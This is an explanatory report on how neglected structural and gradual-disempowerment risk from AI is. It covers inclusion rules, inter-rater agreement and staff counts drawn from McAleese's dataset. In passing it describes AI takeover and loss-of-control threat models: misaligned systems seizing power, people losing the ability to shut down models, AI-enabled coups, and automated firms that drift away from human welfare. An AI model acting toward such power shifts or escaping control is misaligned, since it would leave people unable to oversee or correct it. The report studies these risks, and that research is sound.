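# Estimating how neglected structural and gradual-disempowerment risk from AI is

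## What neglectedness and structural AI risk mean

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. People choosing between problems use it to help estimate how much one more researcher or dollar would achieve. Structural AI risk comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from one system failing or one person misusing it. Its best-known form is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles.

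Some of the people who work on that risk say that far too few people do. Others point out that economists, historians and political scientists have studied the same forces for decades. Both can be right, depending on whether one counts only work on the risk itself or also research on those forces.

### Neglectedness, importance and tractability

Neglectedness is one factor in a three-part method for comparing problems. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains the method in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. A problem rates high on importance if it affects many people, badly and for a long time. It rates high on tractability if a given increase in resources would solve a good part of it. (80,000 Hours' own words for these two are "scale" and "solvability", as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* notes, so the same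 method turns up under two sets of names.)

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each additional person working on a problem adds less than those who came before. In the 2000s, by 80,000 Hours' figures, a donor could have saved a life for roughly $300 (at 2025 prices) by helping to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa. Organisations such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

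The fact that few people work on a problem is not enough reason to work on it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a cartoon about a campaign to bring back Crystal Pepsi, a discontinued soft drink, which is neglected but not important. A field may also be empty because nobody can see anything useful to do in it. The guide allows one exception to the diminishing returns in the apple tree analogy. When fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, the next few may achieve more than the earlier ones did.

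There is some reason to expect structural risk to be neglected, even before anyone counts the resources devoted to it. 80,000 Hours observes that causes with victims people can picture get much more support than abstract or distant ones. A slow shift in who holds power has no single victim or culprit. But this is only an expectation, and the field could still turn out to be crowded.

### Accident, misuse and structure

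In 2019, AI risks were usually divided into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm that a person causes with AI, either deliberately or through unethical use, such as by releasing a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video) to disrupt politics. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed a third perspective.

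Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence works because each side knows the other could still strike back after a first attack. Suppose AI becomes good enough at collecting and sifting data to locate submarines and missiles that used to be safe. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have made war more likely, even if the war itself involved no AI system. They leave open how plausible this is, but use it to show that harm can occur when every machine works as designed and nobody acts with malice.

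To find a remedy for misuse or an accident, one asks which person or engineer should have acted differently. Structural risk stays roughly the same after any one actor changes course, because another actor under the same pressure will do much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than the particular skier who set it off. Rohin Shah drew a similar distinction in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

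The three headings overlap, which makes counting difficult. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss an accident with a structural cause, the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky driving would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because their unit was under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. On that view, asking what share of AI risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" should get, makes sense only after specifying which risks are meant. The post concedes that some risks arise mostly from structure. Its examples include stories in which competent people without bad intentions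 gradually hand control to AI because that is the only way to stay competitive.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned stories of that kind into an explicit argument. Economies, governments and cultures today often give people something like what they want, though not always and not for everyone. They argue that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. A government that ruins its workers, taxpayers and soldiers loses the labour, revenue and defence it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, implicit kind of control accounts for most of the effect, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

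In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. People earn money by making things for others, and their spending decides what gets made. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left workers free to move into more complex ones. If AI can do the complex tasks too, and more cheaply, workers stop earning wages and consumers lose their say over what gets made. The first signs might look encouraging. In a simplified model in the paper, based loosely on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

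Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses ground to one that lets AI make them, and states put the same pressure on each other.

For the state, the nearest precedent is the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Such governments tend to answer less to the public, since they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that lived on the profits of AI companies would be in a similar position. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt, but automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check too.

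A less familiar argument, about culture, is that ideas and customs have always depended on people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and select cultural material themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy believers.

One might hope that a healthy system would rescue a failing one, say that governments would tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job. Kulveit and colleagues have three replies:

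- Influence between systems works in either direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes, and AI companies can lobby in the same way.
- A rescue moves the burden elsewhere. Citizens who live on state support have lost their leverage as taxpayers, while the state has gained leverage over them, so everything now hangs on the state staying benign.
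- The incentive to replace people applies in all the systems at once, and there may be no healthy one left to do the rescuing.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but lose the power to direct events. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run industry can use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and end in extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

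All of this could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their operators ask. The risk taxonomy *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

Kulveit and colleagues published a version of the argument as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It reasons from history and economics and reports no experiment. Much of the argument depends on two premises. The first is that AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this argument and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption that such accounts share. The second premise is that institutions treat people well mainly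 because they need them, and that law or moral conviction would not hold for long without that need. Rentier states lend this some support, but they are an imperfect test because they still employ human soldiers and officials. Duvenaud himself told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of a huge machine economy forever. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile for career-changers, adds the objection that capable and obedient AI might help people notice the danger and avoid it.

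### What to compare it with, and what to count

A number such as "fifty researchers" means little without a comparison, so this report uses three neighbouring areas for comparison. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. (Kulveit and colleagues also call economies and states "aligned" when they satisfy what people want, which is a different use of the word.) Work on misuse tries to prevent people from deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. AI ethics studies the harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

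Kulveit and colleagues say that concerns about misuse and about misaligned systems abruptly seizing power have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Areas of work on AI's risks overlap. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the erosion of privacy among AI's possible structural effects, but an AI ethicist would also consider it part of their field.

One can count the people, the money (grants and budgets) or the publications in each area. People are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their week on a subject count as one. Publications are the easiest to search for, though a search finds only those that use the expected words. The counts may differ. For example, a tenured historian may write three relevant papers without appearing in any grant database for AI safety.

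### Who uses the answer, and why they disagree

Funders use estimates of neglectedness to decide where a grant would make the most difference. According to an older edition of 80,000 Hours' guide, the method builds on work by Open Philanthropy, a foundation with billions of dollars to give. Career advisers use these estimates too, and 80,000 Hours tells its readers to estimate roughly how many people and how much funding a problem already has. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, it suggests that more people should work on clarifying the issue, while stressing its own uncertainty about the risk.

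Researchers looking for a topic may get quick results in a field where little work has been done. One of the paper's co-authors posted a list of open questions, *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, and guessed that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. If that is right, the field still has many easy problems, but the guess comes from someone who wants to recruit researchers.

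In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called gradual disempowerment "massively understudied" and said that, in relative terms, it was even more underinvested in than research on sudden loss of control. He added that "in a sense it's less neglected", because much of the remedy is better forecasting, coordination and government, and nobody is against better institutions. He thinks the neglected part is designing institutions that use AI as a tool and take seriously a future in which machines can do everything people do. He complained that most economists still build models in which AI ends up complementing human labour.

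Zwetsloot and Dafoe made both parts of this point six years earlier. They wrote that social scientists and historians spend much of their careers studying how wars, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily intending them. But outside economics, with some exceptions, these scholars had been slow to pay attention to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the first part, since its account of the state relies on Charles Tilly's 1990 history of European states and a 1987 study of rentier states, neither of which is about AI.

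A paper that Kulveit and colleagues cite shows how hard the line is to draw. MacInnes and co-authors argued in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024 that competition between states strongly influences how far they support human flourishing, and that a seemingly beneficial technology can leave people worse off if it favours unequal states. Duvenaud and others later invited a political science student to present the idea at a workshop on society after human-level AI. Another participant responded with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers keep spending on welfare. Duvenaud was delighted and spoke of the beginnings of a field, though a political scientist could fairly reply that the field already existed.

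## Deciding which work counts as structural-risk research

The same six papers can give a count of one or six, depending on the inclusion rule. The rule could classify a paper by its stated purpose, its subject, the causal mechanism it addresses, or how someone could use its results. All four are reasonable definitions of working on a problem, but they lead to different errors.

### Four rules for inclusion

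Stated purpose is the easiest criterion to check. Work counts if the paper's abstract or the group's website gives structural AI risk as its main concern. But this method relies on researchers to describe their work accurately. An engineer can add a sentence about human influence to a paper's introduction without changing the experiment, and has more reason to do so once funders take an interest in the topic.

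The purpose rule can also leave out people who had the idea before it had a name. Kulveit and colleagues list several in their survey of earlier work. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 about evolutionary development slowly eroding human potential or values, and Paul Christiano wrote in 2019 about a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Neither used the phrase "gradual disempowerment", so anyone counting this work has to look for the aim rather than the words. Even then, they may miss the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people. That would be a severe form of disempowerment, but economists would normally present such a paper as economics.

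Classifying work by subject means picking a topic, such as AI's effects on the economy and the state, and counting everything about it. Keyword searches work roughly this way. This rule would count a guide to using chatbots in a tax office, even if the guide had nothing to do with who holds power. It would also leave out research on remedies that doesn't mention AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Political scientists could study any of these without mentioning AI.

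The mechanism rule comes closest to the definition of structural risk. The counter lists the steps that lead to harm, for example from cheaper AI labour to lower wages to less influence for consumers. Research counts if it helps to explain, measure or interrupt one of those steps. This brings together work that goes by different names, but which work is included depends a lot on how the counter words the steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* groups Kulveit and colleagues with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, since both describe a gradual process. In Kasirzadeh's version, AI-related threats build up and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that needs no trigger. A counter who writes "institutions erode" will include both, but one who writes "nobody needs people's work any more" might exclude Kasirzadeh.

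Which studies count also depends on the direction of influence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI affects the structure of a situation and how existing structures affect AI, and they give the Uber crash as an example of the second. If structural risk covers only AI's effect on structure, a study of why rushed companies skip safety checks is mainly about accidents. It may belong in a broad count, but not in a narrow one.

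The mechanism rule wrongly includes old work that doesn't involve AI, such as the 1987 study of rentier states. It also excludes a fellowship that is plainly part of the effort, because the fellowship trains people to work on structural risk rather than addressing a particular step.

The last test is whether the result would help somebody reduce the risk. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for machine-learning researchers who want to reduce existential risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) make the best case for applying this test generously. They call it simplistic to require all work to show that it reduces risk directly. Complex systems fail through feedback loops and many contributing factors, so anyone who insists on a direct link to a specific failure will miss indirect causes such as competitive pressure, poor incentives or a weak safety culture, and structural risk consists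 largely of such causes.

The use rule, which counts work that could help reduce the risk, could include nearly anything. A cheaper opinion poll might help people steer their government, and so might a good history of trade unions. The rule can also exclude criticism. A paper that finds a flaw in the argument that AI could gradually disempower people gives nobody a way to reduce the risk, yet its author has obviously worked on the problem.

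Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a partial solution in their "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. It has separate questions on how the work is intended to reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, and which contributing factors it affects diffusely. Someone counting papers could also record these answers separately and decide later how broadly to count. The answers would still be the researchers' own, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single response determines whether a paper is relevant.

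### The strict and broad counts

The strict count includes only work whose stated main purpose is to understand or reduce structural AI risk. Because the purpose can be to understand the risk, critics' work can count too. The broad count adds work by AI safety, governance or ethics groups that bears on structural risk but has a different main purpose.

"Bears on" could mean almost anything, so it needs a limit. Based on the mechanism rule, a sensible limit is that a paper must study, measure or try to change some step in the way AI shifts incentives or power. A paper does not count just because someone could apply its results to structural risk in a way its authors never considered.

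Here is how the rules and the two counts treat six kinds of work.

| Work | Purpose | Subject | Mechanism | Use | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Study of AI-enabled coups | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Out | In |
| Multi-agent safety benchmark | No | No | Depends on the test | Yes | Out | In if it tests a shift in power or incentives |
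| Forecast of AI's effect on wages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Out | In only if an AI safety, governance or ethics group produced it |
| Competition-law paper on AI firms | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Out | In only if an AI safety, governance or ethics group produced it |
| Alignment method that could help people supervise AI-run institutions | No | No | No, unless its authors study that use | Yes | Out | Out, unless its authors study that use |

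The coup study is the most debatable entry. Coups are planned, and planned harm is misuse, but AI may also make coups easier for a structural reason, by removing the need for soldiers' cooperation. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a scale from law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Coup plotters intend harm, while a firm that replaces its workforce may know about the side effects without wanting them, which is closer to what people usually mean by structural. The strict count therefore excludes the coup study, though someone who thinks all concentration of power is one problem would include it.

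The contents of the benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) matter more than its name. If it checks whether two delivery robots avoid collisions, it is multi-agent safety work but has nothing to do with power, so the broad count should leave it out. The broad count should include it if it simulates competing companies and measures whether their AI agents come to trade mostly with one another, because dealing with people is slower. That simulation resembles the "production web" that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023, in which automated companies end up with no incentive to protect human well-being.

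Research on wages and competition seems easier to classify, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe list labour displacement and monopolistic markets as possible structural effects of AI. A wage forecast is even more useful if it shows who receives the income. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. But the broad count includes a forecast from an AI governance institute and excludes an identical one from a central bank.

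This limit is a bit arbitrary, but without it the count would include much of labour economics and competition law, and would no longer show how many people had taken up AI risk. The central bank's forecast still has value as adjacent work, which can get partial credit separately.

A loose rule for what counts as structural-risk research distorts the estimate most when it is applied to alignment methods. Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to disobey, so aligning a single system does not address its mechanism, although better ways to check one model's work might well help people supervise a ministry that AI largely runs. If every alignment method counts as structural because someone might use it that way, the same papers also appear on both sides of the comparison between structural risk and alignment, and structural risk can never look neglected. A paper on an alignment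 method should count only if it addresses the institutional problem, for example by testing whether officials can use the method to catch a bad decision.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

Few people have time to read thousands of papers closely, so people who count them rely on keywords and categories. "Systemic" is not a safe synonym for "structural", even though Kulveit and colleagues use it in their subtitle.

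In the EU AI Act, "systemic" refers mainly to the scale of the harm and the power of the model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. In a Q&A about the Act, the Commission describes systemic risk more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact.

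The safety chapter of the EU's code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) makes this concrete. Providers who follow it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

These risks mostly involve misuse or the failure of a particular system. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), even "loss of control" means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is much narrower than losing influence over the economy and the state.

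The Code does include some structural risks. Concentration of power and threats to democratic processes and economic security are among the examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks. Gradual disempowerment would also match some of the characteristics that the Code says contribute to a risk being systemic, such as having compounding effects and being difficult to reverse. It fits less well with two others, which are that the harm can happen quickly and that a small number of actors can trigger it. So a company could assess gradual disempowerment under the Code, but someone who counted every "systemic risk" assessment as structural would mostly be counting work on weapons, hacking and rogue models.

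The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of evidence by a large group of experts, uses "systemic risks" to mean broader societal risks from the deployment of AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models, and notes that the AI Act uses the term differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks. It puts loss of control under "malfunctions", although the EU Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

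The autonomy risk is closer to structural risk, but still not the same. The 2026 edition describes it as AI affecting people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Someone who relies too heavily on a chatbot could suffer from that even if no institution changed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "systemic safety" for a third collection of topics: machine learning for cyberdefence, machine learning to improve political leaders' judgement, and cooperative AI, which tries to make AI systems better at cooperating with people and each other. The hazard in their paper that most resembles gradual disempowerment is "enfeeblement", in which organisations hand control to AI to keep up, and people become economically irrelevant and have little reason to learn anything. But the research they recommend against enfeeblement comes from their alignment category, such as work on making AI systems averse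 to gaining power.

Hendrycks and Mazeika roughly rate how neglected each topic is, and give all three systemic-safety topics the top rating. One of those topics is cyberdefence, and none is enfeeblement as such, so quoting the ratings without the definitions could easily mislead readers into thinking structural risk was shown to be badly neglected in 2022. The paper also covers empirical machine-learning research and leaves out policy work, so it could not have measured the whole effort.

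### Projects that belong under several headings

Reading the work itself solves the problem of misleading labels, but some projects belong in more than one category. Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, separates three routes to it in *New 80k problem profile*: power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, which is the claim that states and firms stop investing in people they no longer need.

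Hadshar writes that people often work on measures that help with only one of these. She suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, could help with all three. Records of this use might expose a small group preparing to seize power, and might also show how much of the economy's decision-making had moved to AI.

The three routes also overlap. Hadshar is unsure whether the best time to stop a power grab is late, when it looks like one, or early, when it looks more like a gradual erosion of checks and balances. Someone working on the early stage could describe their project as either coup prevention or disempowerment research. Hadshar calls her split "opportunistic" because she based it on papers she likes, and says she would be surprised if it were the best one.

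Suppose someone counting structural-risk research has to classify 12 transparency projects using a scheme that puts power grabs under misuse, and gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse under structural risk.

Single labels put each project under one main heading. If the person counting sees stopping power grabs as the most obvious purpose, the count is 12 misuse projects and no structural ones. Someone else could reasonably choose gradual disempowerment and get the reverse. Single labels are easy to add up, but the total can leave out a theme that many projects address and few have as their main purpose.

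If projects can have multiple labels, each one counts in full under every heading that fits. Twelve projects that each fit both misuse and structural risk would then count as 12 misuse projects and 12 structural ones, for a total of 24. This works for counting how many projects touch on structural risk, but it is misleading if someone adds the totals together or reads them as amounts of effort.

Fractional labels divide each project so that its shares add up to one. If each of the three routes gets a third, the 12 projects count as 8 structural and 4 misuse, and the total is still 12.

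Fractions are the best of these options for comparing effort, provided that the shares reflect how the work was divided. An equal split needs no judgement, but a team that thinks about coups all week would still have two-thirds of its work counted as structural. A researcher can say that she spends two days a week on a subject, but it is harder to say what 40% of a paper is. Raters can probably only estimate shares in rough steps, such as quarters, and they should keep the original list of headings so that others can try a different split. A fraction divides a work between headings, whereas a credit weight discounts adjacent work for being less direct.

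### Measuring agreement between raters

If the rules are clear, two people who classify the same papers separately should mostly agree. The percentage of papers on which they agree can be a misleading check for a rare category, because it can be very high even when they disagree about much of what belongs in it.

Take 1,000 abstracts. Each rater marks 50 of them, or 5%, as structural-risk research, and the two raters agree on 950 of the 1,000.

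| | Rater B: structural | Rater B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: structural** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Rater A: other** | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 95% of the abstracts, but almost all of that agreement comes from the 925 papers that neither marked as structural. Rater B marked only 25 of the 50 papers that rater A marked.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The formula is

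κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, imagine that each rater marks 5% of the abstracts at random. Both would mark the same one as structural 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both would mark it as other 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Together that makes 90.5%. So

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These raters achieved slightly less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

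If rater B marked all 1,000 abstracts as "other" without reading them, she would still agree with rater A on 950 of them, or 95%. But the agreement expected by chance would also be 95%, so kappa would be zero.

The same percentage agreement can therefore be good or bad, depending on how common the category is. If each rater had put half of the papers in the category and they had agreed on 95%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.90. It is unwise to compare a kappa for structural risk directly with one for a much larger category, such as technical alignment, because equally careful raters may get a lower kappa for the rarer category.

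Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If they both treat every mention of "systemic risk" in the EU's sense as structural, they could agree perfectly and count the wrong papers. This form of kappa also works on yes-or-no labels, so raters who use fractions need a different measure, or should first test whether they agree on which headings apply.

In the example, both raters agree on 25 papers, and at least one of them chose 75. Each would still report a total of 50, so a reader who saw only the totals might think the count was solid. It is better to publish the range of 25 to 75 and have a third person read the 50 disputed papers in full. A common topic among those papers, such as coups, should also show which part of the rule needs rewriting.

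## Counting the people who work on it

Estimating how many people work on structural risk involves listing the relevant organisations, estimating how many staff each has, and deciding what share of them work on structural risk, then adding academics and independent researchers outside those organisations. Stephen McAleese's dataset, built to measure how fast AI safety as a whole is growing, is a useful starting point.

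### McAleese's dataset

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites to estimate how many staff they had. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, also shared data with him. Many of the non-technical organisations do other work too, so he guessed what fraction of their people focused on AI safety. The dataset is therefore one person's informed guesses, many of them round numbers.

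Each organisation has a single category. All 40 of the technical staff he credits to Anthropic come under interpretability, which is research into what happens inside AI models, whatever they actually work on. The technical organisations that were still active in 2025 add up as follows:

| Category | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
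| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned model could do) | 11 |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 |
| Seven smaller categories | 20 |
| **Total** | **604** |

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 and found that FTEs grew by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. At 21%, the number of FTEs doubles about every three and a half years, and his 2025 estimate of 604 would have grown to roughly 730 by September 2026. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later estimated.

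The growth rate is weaker evidence than the total. Each organisation has a founding year but only one staff figure, so the curve mostly shows when new organisations appeared, not how existing teams grew. Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the table, but it is very unlikely to have had that many in its first year. If the early figures are too high, the true growth rate was higher than 21%. One reader thought the curve was flattening in 2025. McAleese replied that the year wasn't over, so he couldn't yet include every organisation that would start in it.

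His text and his tables also disagree in several places:

- He writes that the technical dataset has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. The table has 69 rows, which do add up to 629, but the totals printed at the bottom are 70 and 645. (Three organisations with 25 FTEs had closed, which leaves the 604 above.)
- For non-technical work he gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.
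- He names the safety of large language models as one of the three largest categories by both organisations and FTEs. By FTEs, evaluations are larger in his own table.
- He fits a straight line to non-technical growth and describes it as about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The 30% can only be some kind of average.

These slips matter little for the total. The active technical rows and the non-technical rows add up to 1,093, close enough to 1,100. Who is missing from the rows and how McAleese divided people's time matter much more.

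### Objections to the dataset

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research centre, commented that McAleese had in fact counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The researcher said this misses many academics who work on AI safety almost full time but don't use that label or belong to such a group. The researcher agreed that the method also overcounts, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but expected the undercount to be larger.

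McAleese agreed. He gave the example of someone who sees herself as a language-model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count leaves her out completely, and he suggested he might add an "other" category for people like her.

The same commenter pointed out that the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and that American programmes under the heading "responsible AI" might belong there too. He asked what rule McAleese used to decide what counts as AI safety. McAleese told another reader that he had included organisations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). This rule excludes a lot of work on existing systems, and which contributions count as significant is largely a matter of judgement.

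The only direct check on a staff figure came from the same exchange. McAleese had counted 10 FTEs at CHAI, while the commenter, who worked there, estimated 18 from its website after allowing for people who worked on other things. One case can't show how large the typical error is, but if McAleese could be that far off for a well-known centre with a public staff page, his figures for small groups deserve at least as much doubt.

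Sean, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, objected instead that the table's figure of 25 FTEs for the centre was too high. The centre's work ranges across AI governance, ethics and the humanities, and he guessed that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to governing transformative AI. He expected the same problem with other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he might have overestimated some of the fractions and could lower the centre's.

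Sean was also puzzled that the lists treated AI companies inconsistently. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list, which now includes OpenAI as well as DeepMind but still omits Anthropic.

The count probably leaves out more academics than it wrongly includes staff at broad centres, so 1,100 is more likely to be too low than too high. For structural risk, the direction of the error is less clear. Broad centres make up most of the higher estimate below, which could make it too high, but a list of safety organisations would also miss the economists and political scientists who work on this risk.

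### A first count for structural risk

Neither table has a category for structural risk. One reader asked whether the analysis covered only misalignment, or also misuse and gradual disempowerment. McAleese replied, without mentioning gradual disempowerment, that the technical organisations worked on a variety of risks, including misalignment and misuse. Anyone who wants to estimate how many people work on structural risk therefore has to pick out the relevant rows by hand.

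Three organisations come closest to qualifying for the strict count, which requires structural risk to be a group's main purpose. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) led the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, according to 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment. Formation Research studies lock-in, the danger that a bad state of affairs becomes permanent. Forethought, an Oxford research group, explores how advanced AI could change society. Five more groups might contribute, judging by their categories or the breadth of their work.

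| Organisation | McAleese's category | FTEs | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Interdisciplinary | 5 | 5 |
| Formation Research | Lock-in risk research | 2 | 7 |
| Forethought | Research | 8 | 15 |
| PIBBSS | Interdisciplinary | 5 | 20 |
| Vincent Conitzer's research group | Multi-agent alignment | 8 | 28 |
| Softmax | Multi-agent alignment | 3 | 31 |
| AI Objectives Institute | Research | 16 | 47 |
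| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Research | 25 | 72 |

The first three have 15 FTEs, or about 1.4% of 1,100. All eight have 72, or about 6.5%.

Fifteen FTEs is too high for those three organisations' work on structural risk, because it assumes that everyone there works on nothing else. Forethought is the clearest problem, since two of its researchers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and the strict count excludes studies of coups. If only half of the three organisations' work qualified, the total would be 7.5 FTEs, or 0.7%.

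But 15 could easily be too low as an estimate of everyone who works mainly on structural risk. Neither table includes David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, or Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Because the count is so small, adding five missing researchers would raise it by a third, while adding five alignment researchers would hardly change the 604.

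The figure of 72 assumes, more crudely, that five broad groups work entirely on structural risk. Sean estimated that about a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's work is relevant to transformative AI, which would reduce its 25 FTEs to about 6 and the total to 53. Even that is generous as a count of structural risk work, because the part he had in mind includes a large team that mainly does technical evaluations. Counting a quarter of the staff at all five broad groups and everyone at the first three gives 29 FTEs, or 2.7%. Nobody has measured these shares, and this total applies Sean's guess about one centre to four others, but a quarter is more plausible than 100%.

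The broad count could also be higher than 72. It includes relevant work by any AI safety, governance or ethics group, and large organisations may do some of it in small teams. The 72 includes nobody from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has 40 FTEs in the table, or the European AI Office, which has 50. The non-technical table has 440 FTEs outside Forethought, the AI Objectives Institute and the Leverhulme Centre. If a tenth of their time went to questions about incentives and power, that would add 44 FTEs, more than those three organisations combined. The broad total therefore depends mostly on how much time large organisations devote to structural risk, which their staff pages don't show.

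All these staff figures date from September 2025. Anyone who uses them should check the eight organisations' current staff pages, record the date, and ask at least the larger groups how their staff divide their time. The checks matter most for the smallest groups, because a single hire can change their size a lot: one new researcher at Formation Research would increase its size by half.

### Finding the people whom the list misses

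Staff pages omit people who work on contract or with a grant. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited applications by February 2026 from outsiders who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or AI-enabled coups. The support on offer included consulting contracts, seed funding and introductions to funders. Someone on such a contract might work on the problem all year without appearing on any organisation's website.

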